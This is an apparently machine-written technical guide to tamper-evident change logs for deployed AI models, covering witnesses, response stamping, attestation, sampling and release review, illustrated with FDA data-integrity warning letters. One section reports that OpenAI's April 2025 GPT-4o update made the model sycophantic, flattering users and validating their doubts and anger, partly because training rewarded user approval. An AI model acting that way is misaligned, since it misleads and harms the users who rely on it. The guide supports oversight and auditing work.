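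Newer systems use witnesses, which are outside organisations that remember the last root they signed for a log. When the log grows, the operator sends each witness the new root and a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof is valid. Auditors accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but several are needed to rule out the operator showing different versions of the log to different people.

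Suppose an auditor requires signatures from N of M witnesses. Two conflicting roots would need N signatures each, so at least 2N − M witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If the auditor requires three signatures out of five, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both roots accepted. If the auditor requires four, the company would have to corrupt at least three witnesses, but it also couldn't publish a valid root while two of the five were offline.

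Witnesses also need to be independent of each other. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 devices built for witnessing, but one team, TrustFabric, operates the network. Transparency.dev says all 15 rely on TrustFabric's reputation alone, and it wants more organisations to join. An AI company that chose five of its own investors as witnesses would have a similar problem, even if five witnesses were numerically enough.

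Witness signatures can include the time, so they can replace a separate timestamping service. The timestamps also guard against a simpler trick, in which the operator hides recent entries by serving an old root. Valsorda's first version lacked this check, and adding it took about 15 lines of code. The service also publishes a fresh root once a day when nothing has changed, which helps outsiders tell a quiet log from one that has stopped. *Updates in witness ecosystem* (2024), a presentation at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists backup among the other services a witness might offer.

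### When the cryptography gets old

People may need to check a log many years after it was written, and its signatures can become forgeable in that time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They said they will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

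Anyone who could forge the signatures of a log's witnesses could invent its whole history. Many transparency logs use Ed25519, a signature method that isn't one of the post-quantum standards. A company starting a log now should therefore ask whether its own signing software and that of its witnesses support those standards.

Under the Certificate Transparency specification, a log can't change its algorithms partway through its life, so the operator has to freeze it and start a new one. For a change log, the first entry in the new log should be the final root of the old one, and the company should get that root signed with the new method while people can still trust the old signatures. If the old hash function has a weakness, the company would also have to hash all the old entries again with a new function before the old one fails, because a forger might otherwise be able to alter an old entry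 without changing the root.

### What a perfect proof leaves out

The audit trail at Intas had no entry for the change. As far as the FDA's documents show, nobody at Intas or its supplier edited the trail. If Intas had kept it in a Merkle tree with a dozen honest witnesses, every proof would have been valid, and the replaced signature would still have gone unnoticed.

The tree would have helped only if it had also covered the batch records. Each time an employee signed a page, the software would have added a hash of that page to the log, and the altered page would no longer have matched its hash. For the same reason, someone at an AI company has to compare the hashes in its log with the models, prompts and settings its servers are using.

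These methods expose later changes to entries, but they can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it or that staff recorded every change. If Amina Okafor had invented the 14 customers in entry 1048, the entry would still have had a valid hash, a valid timestamp and a full set of witness signatures. Witnesses don't help with either problem, because they check only how the log grows, not its contents.

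### Cost and strength when the company owns every server

An AI company that runs its own models may control the servers, the storage, the clocks and the logging software. Methods for protecting the log differ in what the company could still do if its managers decided to rewrite it.

| Method | Main cost | What it protects against | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage on its own machines | Extra storage, mostly for old weights | Accidents and ordinary staff | Replace the disks |
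| Hash chain or Merkle tree kept inside | Some programming | Careless edits | Rebuild the whole log |
| Outside timestamps | One short message per root | Backdating | Have two versions timestamped |
| Encrypted copy held outside | Storage, a contract and care of the key | Loss, and changes made after copying | Withhold the key |
| Several outside witnesses | Programming, and finding independent organisations | Rewriting and split versions | Enter something false, or leave a change out |

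The first two methods are still worth having, because most threats to a log come from someone less powerful than the whole company, such as one administrator or a supplier's technician. Write-once storage is cheap for log entries but costs more for old weights, since one 16-bit copy of support-7 is 60 gigabytes, about ten thousand times the size of the entries for 3,000 changes.

The outside methods don't take much work either. Valsorda used free software to add a Merkle tree log to the key service in about 250 lines of code, and needed fewer than 500 for all the transparency features. A large AI company would have more work to do because it has more systems to connect, but most of the difficult cryptography already exists. An operator can also apply to add its log to a shared list of logs that witnesses sign. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that picks up additions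 to such lists every 15 minutes, though it is for testing and its operator warns of bugs.

Confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse to share roots, because a root is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the prompts or weights it covers. Frequent roots reveal how often the company changes something, which a competitor might like to know, but the company can hide this by sending them at fixed intervals.

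Anyone who controls the log can rewrite an entry undetected until its root is published, so longer intervals between roots leave more time for tampering. With a daily root, an employee who edited a prompt at 3 a.m. might have until the evening to alter the record. Publishing a root every minute would leave almost no time and would add up to about 46 kilobytes a day.

A company that can't yet find several witnesses can start by sending its roots to one outsider with a reason to check them, such as its auditor or a large customer. The outsider needs software that tests each new root against the last one and raises an alarm if the proof fails. Valsorda compares a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody can restore, so someone inside or outside the company must also read the entries.

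## Showing that the log is complete

Reading the entries in a log can't reveal a missing one, but an AI company can look for traces that unrecorded changes left outside the log. In several FDA cases, inspectors found unrecorded tests this way.

### Unreported tests at Ava

The FDA (2026) inspected Ava Inc.'s drug plant in Willowbrook, Illinois, in October 2025 and sent the company a warning letter on 14 April 2026. Analysts shared one username and password for the liquid chromatography equipment that measured impurities, and their administrator rights let them change and delete data. Inspectors found several deleted gas chromatography sequences in the recycle bin. These included stability tests, which show how well a drug lasts in storage, and system suitability tests, which check that the instrument is fit to measure a sample.

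Ava replied that an employee had broken its procedure by deleting the files without telling a supervisor. It also said that a software update had let users bypass "User-Security Access Restrictions", and that it had since switched off automatic updates. The FDA called the reply inadequate, partly because Ava gave too little detail about how managers would make sure the fixes worked. Switching off automatic updates is a weak remedy because somebody will eventually install an update by hand. An AI company could instead test, after each update, that an ordinary account still can't delete a log entry.

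Ava also had an infrared spectrometer, which identifies a substance by the wavelengths it absorbs. Its audit trail showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but the daily usage log and other testing records showed that staff had tested drugs on it in that period. An analyst said the system often crashed, which might explain the gap, though the FDA found that Ava had not properly analysed the effects of the crashes. The usage log showed that the audit trail was incomplete, but not whether the trail had failed or somebody had erased it.

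Analysts at Ava also made "trial" injections of real samples. In one impurity test, an analyst injected a sample as a trial, then repeated the injection from another vial position. Both results met the specification, and Ava reported the better one. In a gas chromatography test, the first trial result was too high. After a second trial, the analyst repeated the injections from a different position and got a passing result, which Ava reported. Ava did not report or investigate the failures, and the laboratory notebook had no record of anyone preparing those samples.

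Ava's gas chromatography procedure required a trial injection before each sequence, "only for information purposes", and excluded it from the raw data. The FDA found it particularly concerning that a written procedure directed staff away from basic requirements. Analysts kept making trial injections for liquid chromatography after Ava dropped that requirement in 2022. They didn't save the results in the batch record for the active ingredients they tested, but the system's activity log listed sample runs from the trial position between October 2023 and October 2025.

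### A failed batch and a folder called "Test"

Shimoga Chemicals, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, makes clomiphene citrate, an active ingredient that it sold to the United States for pharmacies to make into medicines. According to a warning letter of 13 July (FDA, 2026), one injection from a batch failed its assay, the test of how much active ingredient it contains. The failed result was in the laboratory's electronic data, but the batch record contained only a different result. The quality unit had no procedure for reviewing electronic data and had not looked at it, and the firm released the batch to the US market. Shimoga recalled the drug in May 2026, and the FDA put the firm on import alert in June.

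The firm had documented no laboratory incidents or investigations of failed results for at least two years. A clean record over such a long period is a good reason to check the raw data, though it might reflect careful work. There is the same reason to check an AI team's raw data if the team releases changes every week but never logs a failed test or a reversal.

*FDA Posts Warning Letter for Hospira Facility in Italy*, from the trade association DCAT, describes a letter of 31 March 2015 about an inspection of a Hospira plant in Liscate the previous May. The server for raw chromatography data had a folder named "Test", and analysts could delete anything they saved there. In the letter's text, which the software firm Ofni Systems reproduces, the FDA says that someone had deleted files from the folder and that newer backups overwrote older ones. The audit trail did not cover the folder, so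 Hospira could not establish what the injections were, who had made them or when the files were deleted.

Hospira added controls to prevent deletions on that drive, but the FDA objected that the firm had not shown how it would protect new folders. The agency evaluated the corrective actions and sent the plant a close-out letter in June 2017 (FDA, 2017). RAPS reported in 2015 that similar deficiencies had led to warning letters for more than a dozen Indian drug companies.

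An organisation that says its deleted files were only copies can support this by matching each one with its original. The FDA (2021) found about 36 deleted files or folders in a recycle bin at Missouri Analytical Laboratories, a contract laboratory in St Louis. The laboratory said they were working copies and that the originals were still in its database, but the FDA faulted it for not carrying out a retrospective review.

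### Finding a second record

Ava's usage log was useful because people kept it separately from the audit trail, presumably to keep track of the equipment. A crash that stops an audit trail doesn't stop an analyst from filling in a usage log, and someone who wants to hide a test has to remember to falsify both. Comparing an audit trail with a record kept for another purpose can therefore reveal omissions.

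AI companies have many such records already.

| Second record | Why the company keeps it | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Billing data | To charge customers | Answers from a system outside the log |
| Server rental bills | To pay for machines | Servers that never reported a version |
| Code repository | To share and merge code | Released code with no log entry |
| Experiment results | To choose between versions | Versions that users received but nobody logged |
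| Complaints | To help customers | A sudden change in answers with no entry near that date |

Billing data are especially good evidence because a company loses money if it fails to count an answer. Complaints are the weakest evidence, since users may complain about a change that never happened.

The two records also need to come from different systems. If one release program writes both the change log and the list of releases, an engineer who bypasses the program leaves no trace in either, so the two records would still match.

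### Trials that reach real users

Trial injections have close equivalents in AI. An engineer can try a new prompt on a small share of users, on the company's own staff, or on the first few servers in a gradual rollout. Such trials are a sensible way to limit the damage from a bad change, but if the company exempts them from logging, an engineer can send almost anything to users by calling it a trial.

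Unlogged experiments also allow selective reporting. Suppose an engineer tests ten new prompts that are exactly as good as the old one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If the log contains only the winner, the approver sees one good result and has no reason to suspect luck. The experiment's entry should therefore list all ten prompts and their results, just as Ava should have reported its failing injections.

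Staff-only builds need logging even if no customer ever uses them. Otherwise a safety team may test the staff build and believe it has tested the public one. Staff builds can also reach customers by mistake. For example, a telephone company might give everyone on its office network a new build, forgetting that customers in its shops use the same network.

The main risk with gradual rollouts is that the log records only the first stage. For example, an approver may agree to a new model for 5 per cent of customers, and an engineer may later raise the share to 50 per cent by editing one number in the router. The weights and prompt still match the approved entry, so checking only those would miss the change.

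The FDA's objection about new folders at Hospira suggests that reporting to the log should start automatically, and that a new experiment, build or server should receive no traffic until it is reporting its version. Engineers can still test whether a server works by sending it invented questions with known answers, much as a laboratory can test an instrument with a standard instead of a real sample.

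### Stamping each response

To compare the log with what users received, the company can stamp each response with its manifest hash, the time, the server's identity and a random reference number. The server would add the stamp in four steps.

1. When it loads the model, it hashes the weights and keeps the result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that reuses this hash for every answer, which saves a lot of time. Hashing 60 gigabytes at one gigabyte a second takes a minute.
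2. For each request, it hashes the prompt template and settings in use, after all other code has finished adding text.
3. It combines these with the hashes of the other components to get the manifest hash.
4. It attaches the stamp to the response and sends a copy to storage that the engineers who make changes cannot edit.

At the second step, a hash of the prompt file alone would not have covered the old instructions that other code added to Grok's input in July 2025. The server should also limit what each template slot can hold, or someone could put an instruction where a customer's name belongs.

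Software can then group the stamps by hash and look for an approved entry for each hash. Suppose the telephone company does this for 11 November 2026, the day after the change recorded in entry 1049 sent 5 per cent of customers to support-8. The figures are invented.

| Manifest hash | Answers | Approved entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2718ad5 | 136,346 | 1048 | Match |
| 08e3d9f4 | 7,488 | 1049 | Match; 5.2 per cent of answers, as logged |
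| 71d0a3be | 144 | None | Unlogged version |
| No stamp | 22 | None | Server outside the stamping system |

An investigator traces the 144 answers to the staff build, which customers had reached through the shops' Wi-Fi. The 22 unstamped answers came from an old server that an engineer had restarted for a test.

The software also has to check times and shares against the log. If c2718ad5 still appears after the log shows that every customer has moved to support-8, a server has missed the update. If the new model's share rises from 5.2 to 9 per cent without a new log entry, someone has widened the rollout or the router has a fault.

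Finally, the company should compare the total with a count from another system. If its billing data show 144,390 answers that day and the table has only 144,000, then 390 are missing. Some may be duplicates or failed deliveries, but the company needs to account for them. Without this check, it could miss a server that neither stamps its answers nor sends copies to storage.

Stamping each response with a hash that covered the server configuration would probably have shortened Anthropic's search for its 2025 routing error. About 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 responses would have had the wrong hash from the first day of the error.

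### How many responses to check

Looking up a hash takes little compute, so software can check every stamp. Sampling is more useful for slower checks, such as rerunning a request to see whether its stamp is true, or when an outside auditor receives only some of the records.

If an unlogged version produces a fraction f of all answers, the chance of finding it at least once among n random answers is

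P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a version serves 0.1 per cent of traffic, each randomly sampled answer has a 99.9 per cent chance of coming from another version. The chance that 3,000 answers all come from other versions is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, so a sample of that size has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one answer from this version. In general, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/f answers, where f is the version's share of traffic.

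| Share of answers from the unlogged version | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's routing error at first) | 373 | 574 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the service, so a company that gives a billion answers a day needs roughly the same sample as one that gives 144,000. This is true even though 0.1 per cent of the larger company's traffic is a million answers.

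The calculation assumes that the auditor draws answers at random from all traffic. If the router keeps 0.1 per cent of customers on the unlogged version and the auditor takes ten answers from each of 300 customers, the sample has 3,000 answers but only a 26 per cent chance of including an affected customer. An auditor who spreads 3,000 random answers over a month checks 100 a day, and has less than a 10 per cent chance of catching the unlogged version if it runs for only one day.

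If rerunning a request exposes a false stamp only half the time, the auditor needs about 6,000 answers instead of 3,000. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that randomly spot-checks the computations of a model that an outsider cannot see. Outsiders can also run statistical tests on the answers alone, without a log.

Finding no unlogged version in a sample of 3,000 answers doesn't prove that the log is complete. A version that serves 0.01 per cent of traffic has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample that size. Sampling is also a poor substitute for reviewing the log. Adamson Analytical Laboratories offered to review only a subset of its audit trails in future. The FDA called this inadequate because the regulations require firms to review the data, including audit trails, before releasing each batch.

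### Hardware attestation

An engineer who controls the stamping software could make it put the hash of an approved version on answers from an unapproved one, and every stamp would still match a log entry. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software a machine is running, makes this harder.

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a private key that ordinary software can't read, and certifies the matching public key.
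2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before it runs. These hashes are called measurements.
3. A person or device that wants to check the machine sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurements, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the measurements with those of approved software.

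Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that run larger models for the AI features on its devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that an iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public, append-only log can read it. A server with unlogged software therefore can't read the request, whereas a stamp would reveal the software only after the server had answered. Apple also hides the user's identity from the load balancer, which makes it difficult to send one person's requests to an altered server.

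Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of its appearance in the log, or sooner if the relevant updates come out before then. Outsiders can therefore see that a new version exists well before they can examine it.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) rejects running large models entirely in secure hardware because of memory limits and slower performance. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* weakened that objection by announcing that the system would extend to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres for Apple's most demanding AI tasks. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. For the most sensitive components, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor should not be enough to fake it. However, *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that users now have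 to trust more companies and supply chains.

Most AI customers can't get attestation yet. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers it through the interface developers use to call models, although both companies have the underlying technology. The same paper says Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference (running a model inside secure hardware), but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says Anthropic has published a technical approach to it. Both may be right, since Anthropic could have published a design without offering it to customers. The grant paper also reports that a Microsoft Azure service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of its model, runtime and system prompt, which is close to a public list of approved manifests.

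### What attestation cannot cover

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show how it behaves. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that any conclusion about a program's behaviour depends on trusting the program. If Anthropic's servers had attested to their software in August 2025, the measurements could have matched the approved build, because the faulty sampling code was part of that build.

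The hardware's measurements may not include the model weights either. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which the server software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The hardware measures that software but not the weights, so a customer has to trust the software to report the right hash. The software is open source, so anyone can check how it does this. A company that keeps its server code secret would need an independent auditor to read it.

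Prompts and settings can also change outside the measured software. Apple's devices send the prompt, the choice of model and the settings for generating an answer with each request, so a phone update could change the prompt while every server's measurements stayed the same. Some settings on PCC servers can also change while the servers are running, according to a contents list of Apple's security guide captured by ConductAtlas. Apple says the attestation includes all code on a server, but *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* warns that attestation does not prove what each configuration or model means for privacy.

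Attestation also doesn't record who approved a version or why. A company that has neither stamps nor attestation should probably start with stamps, because they are easier to add and can cover the whole manifest. Attestation then provides evidence that the stamping software is the version the company claims.

### Privacy and storage

Stamps take up little space. Each is 64 bytes, with 32 for the manifest hash, 16 for the reference number, and 8 each for the time and server identity. At 144,000 answers a day, the telephone company would store about 3.4 gigabytes a year. A provider with a billion answers a day would need about 23 terabytes a year, which is small for a company of that size.

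Storing the conversations as well would take far more space. If each averages four kilobytes, the telephone company needs 210 gigabytes a year and the large provider about 1.5 petabytes. The risk of someone stealing a complete archive is a bigger problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and families. Apple designed PCC to keep no user data after it sends a response, and PCC servers have no general-purpose logging.

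A company can check for unlogged versions without keeping any of this text. It needs only an hourly count of answers for each manifest hash, and the counts contain nothing about individual customers. But they can't show a customer which version gave a particular answer. For that, the company can put the reference number in the customer's copy of the chat and store the stamp without a name or account number. The customer can then quote the number in a complaint.

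If the wording is disputed, the company also needs a way to confirm that the customer's copy is genuine. It can add a random number to each answer and keep a hash of the result, as it would for a confidential threshold. The number can stay in the customer's copy, so that the company can check the answer only when the customer provides that copy.

Checks that rerun a request need its full text, at least briefly. The company can sample conversations as answers go out, run the checks within an hour and then delete the conversations, keeping only the stamps and results. If a check fails, the company should keep that conversation under restricted access until the investigation ends, because deleting it would destroy the evidence of the unlogged version.

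## Reviewing changes before and after release

Drug makers have to review their audit trails as well as keep them. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA compares this review to checking the crossed-out entries on a paper record. Without the trail, a reviewer would see only a result of 95.5 and have no reason to ask why an analyst had changed it from 94.

US regulations require a review after each significant manufacturing step and another before the firm releases the batch. The FDA applies the same timetable to reviews of the audit trail. The quality unit has to approve the records, though a direct supervisor can do some of the checking. If no regulation sets a timetable, the firm chooses one based on risk. For example, it might review the audit trail for an instrument's operating status less often than the one for changes to test results.

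Under the PIC/S (2021) guide for inspectors, which is not legally binding, the department that produced a record reviews it first, and the quality unit verifies that review where necessary. The guide also calls for a written procedure covering what reviewers should look for and how to search, and for evidence that each review took place. The draft Annex 11 bars people directly involved in the work from reviewing it, so review by a colleague from the same laboratory who was not directly involved could satisfy both documents.

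A drug firm reviews the audit trail before releasing a batch because afterwards it can only recall the batch, and some patients may already have taken the drug. The PIC/S draft allows later review only if the firm can justify the risk of finding an unwarranted change late. An AI company could justify later review more often, since it can restore an old prompt within minutes. But it can't take back advice its chatbot has already given, so a new safety filter needs review before release, while a change to a button's colour can be reviewed afterwards.

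### Hundreds of aborted tests at Sanand

The FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 652067* (2023), a warning letter dated 28 July, concerns another Intas plant, at Sanand in Gujarat. The plant's electronic batch records let staff change manual entries before saving them. During the inspection in late 2022, an inspector watched a production employee alter the reported time of an operation. Quality assurance staff reviewed batch records without reading the audit trails, so they never compared the reported times with the times the system had originally logged. Software could have compared them and listed every difference of more than a few minutes.

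The plant's laboratories also aborted hundreds of chromatography sequences between January 2020 and November 2022. An analyst can have an innocent reason to stop a sequence, such as a leaking pump, but could also stop one because a sample was about to fail. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA therefore asks firms to record, investigate and justify aborted injections. The Sanand laboratory investigated every incident, but the FDA found that it lacked an adequate system for analysing trends and dealing with recurring problems.

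The letter doesn't say what such an analysis would have found. In an invented example, a laboratory has 300 aborted sequences, each plausibly attributed to a pressure fault in its report. If 120 of them come from one of the laboratory's 12 instruments, that instrument probably needs a new pump. If 120 come from one analyst who used all 12 instruments, or from tests of one product, someone should check whether the aborted samples would have failed. A reviewer reading one report at a time would probably miss either pattern.

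### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reviewed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, before releasing it in April 2025, but had to withdraw it within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

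The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. Its training used several reward signals to score the model's responses and made high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

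For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user approval has the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 0.72 to 0.66. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also did well in most automated tests. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the small group who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the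 favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as it should. The company edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates.

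A later New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, found that the team responsible for the model's tone had judged the version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because users came back more often. OpenAI says in its own account that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. The testers' original notes could show which account is right, if OpenAI kept them.

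The problem may also have started before the update. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder says OpenAI went back to its March version, so that version may have had a milder form of the same fault.

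Review records can become legal evidence. Forty-two state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states are also suing the company over risks to vulnerable users, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports.

### Matching the tests to the change

A company can avoid some of these failures by deciding in advance which tests each type of change needs. The table gives a starting point.

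| Type of change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| Weights | The full set of tasks; tests for flattery, false claims and needless refusals; several days of use by expert testers |
| System prompt | The full set of tasks on every model that will receive the prompt, with each new line removed in turn |
| Default reasoning effort | Hard questions scored separately from easy ones |
| Handling of context | Long conversations, and conversations that resume after an hour, a day and a week |
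| Serving software or chips | The same requests through the old and new systems, under light and heavy load |
| Routing | The share of requests that reaches each model, and the quality of each model's answers |
| Safety filter | Harmful messages that it should block and harmless ones that it should let through |

If a release combines several changes, the company should test them together as well as separately. Anthropic adopted part of this approach after its length limits for Claude Code caused a 3 per cent drop on one test. It now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt.

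The log entry should include the expert testers' views, in their own words and under their names. If a tester objects, the approver should have to answer in writing before the release can proceed. The approver could still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI did, but there would be no later dispute about what the testers had said.

### How many test tasks are enough

Small drops in quality are hard to detect. Suppose the old version of a model completes 70 per cent of tasks and the new one completes 67 per cent. The company wants a test with 5 per cent significance, which means a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. It also wants 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop if it is real. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per version is

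n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760.

The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. Raising the power to 90 per cent requires about 5,030 tasks per version. Detecting a drop half as large, from 70 to 68.5 per cent, requires nearly 15,000 at 80 per cent power.

The company can usually manage with far fewer tasks if it runs both versions on the same ones. Many tasks are so easy that both versions complete them, or so hard that both fail, and these reveal nothing about which version is better. If the versions get different results on a share d of the tasks, the number needed is about

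n = 7.85 × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03².

| Share of tasks with different results | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 43.2% (results unrelated) | 3,760 |
| 30% | 2,610 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 5% | 430 |

In the 10 per cent row, the old version completes 6.5 per cent of all tasks that the new one fails, and the new version completes 3.5 per cent that the old one fails. The company runs 860 tasks on both versions, for 1,720 runs instead of 7,520. It won't know in advance the share of tasks on which the versions differ, but it can estimate that share from a trial of a few hundred tasks.

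Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because a model can complete a task once and fail it the next time. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces the role of chance. But repeating the same 50 tasks doesn't test how the model handles kinds of questions they don't include.

Pairing the two models' answers to each question could also show whether the drop of 0.6 points on 10,000 questions in entry 1049 was due to chance. Suppose the compressed model got 130 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 70 right that the original had got wrong. The net loss is 60 questions, with a standard error of about √(130 + 70) ≈ 14. The loss is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the counts were 500 and 440, the net loss would be the same, but the standard error would be about 31 and the result would be borderline.

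Selective reporting can hide a real drop as well as make a useless prompt look good. A test with 80 per cent power to detect a three-point drop misses a real one one time in five. If an engineer can run the test three times on fresh tasks and report the best result, the chance of missing the drop rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. The laboratory at Sanand did something similar when it threw out several failing results, prepared new samples and reported passing results. It blamed contamination, but the FDA noted that the laboratory's investigation never discussed why other samples from the same analysis were unaffected.

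Stopping a test early has a similar effect. If an engineer checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as they look significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. The company should therefore fix the number of tasks and the rule for repeats beforehand, and log every run, including aborted ones.

These calculations don't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. OpenAI could have run any number of tasks without finding the sycophancy, because none of its release tests measured it.

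### Waiting, widening and reversing

Some faults appear only with time, so a risky change should go to a small group of users for a while, called a soak period, before it reaches everyone. Anthropic has promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable, but it hasn't said how long they will last. It also promised that more of its staff would use the same build as the public. If staff use a different build, a soak period can miss faults in the public one.

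The length of the waiting period should depend on how long a fault could take to appear. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 appeared after a break of only an hour, but a tester who never took one would have missed it in a month of work. For the telephone company's support chat, the waiting period for a new model should include the day customers get their monthly bills. A correction to a wrong deadline, like the one in entry 1048, needs no waiting period, because every day of delay would mean more wrong answers.

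The telephone company could then move a new model from 5 per cent of customers to 25 per cent and then to everyone, with a review before each step. This differs from a drug release, where the quality unit makes one decision about a finished batch.

The company should write the conditions for reversal before the rollout starts, because people who have already seen the results might want to explain them away. Suppose 4 per cent of the chat's answers normally lead the customer to ask for a human agent. At the 5 per cent stage of the rollout, the new model gives about 7,500 answers a day, so the company expects 300 such requests, with a standard deviation of √(7,500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 17. A limit of 351 requests a day, three standard deviations above the average, would cause a false alarm about once in 740 days. If the new model raised the true rate to 5 per cent, the company would have about a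 90 per cent chance of noticing on the first day.

This assumes that the requests are independent, which they aren't if one angry customer asks five times. A network failure could also sharply increase requests from all customers, so the company should check for the same rise among customers still using the old model.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| An answer reveals another customer's data | The duty engineer restores the old version at once |
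| More than 351 requests for an agent in a day, with no similar rise on the old model | The duty engineer restores the old version |
| The score on the flattery test falls below its limit | The duty engineer restores the old version |
| An expert tester objects | The rollout stays at its current stage until the approver answers in writing |

The last two conditions are there because users' reactions would not have revealed the fault in GPT-4o. Users liked the model in the A/B test, so a limit on complaints would probably not have stopped the rollout at that stage.

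The company should also rehearse rolling back a change and time how long it takes. OpenAI's full rollback took about a day, and OpenAI needed to edit the prompt as a stopgap.

### Looking for patterns across entries

A reviewer can check every entry and still miss a problem that appears only when someone compares them. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column in Pharmaceutical Online by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a drug company that used AI to grade the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Quality staff approved each grade, and each looked reasonable. Bhandari's review then compared several months of grades by site and found that one site had never received a "high", although some of its problems should have. The model had learned from a plant that made sterile products and relied on words such as "sterile", which rarely came up at this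 site because it only packed medicines.

An AI company could run a similar search of its change log every month. Software can group the entries by author, component, stated reason and result, and a reviewer can look for groups that stand out. For example, one team might abort far more tests than the others, or engineers might have reversed the same filter four times. The reviewer should also look for anything suspiciously rare, such as failed tests.

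Small losses can also accumulate. If an approver accepts any drop below 0.5 percentage points, ten changes that each lower the score by 0.3 points will all pass, and together they could lower it by three points. Comparing each version only with the one before it would not reveal the total loss. The company should keep a complete old configuration, perhaps six months old, and regularly run it against the current one on the same tasks. Some of these tasks need to be new, because engineers may have tuned the newer versions to the old tasks.

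### Who reads the entries

A company that makes 200 changes a day would have about 6,000 log entries a month to review, which would take 500 hours at five minutes each. Almost all the changes would be harmless, and reviewers who rarely find anything wrong are likely to start skimming.

The company can estimate what share of faulty entries reviewers catch by adding invented ones to their queue. The invented entries must stay out of the real log, and someone has to remove them from the queue afterwards. If a reviewer catches 17 out of 20, the best estimate is 85 per cent, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent. Under Europe's draft Annex 22, on AI in drug manufacturing, a firm that tests a model less because a person checks its output should monitor that person's performance "like any other manual process", as quoted by Pharmaceutical Online.

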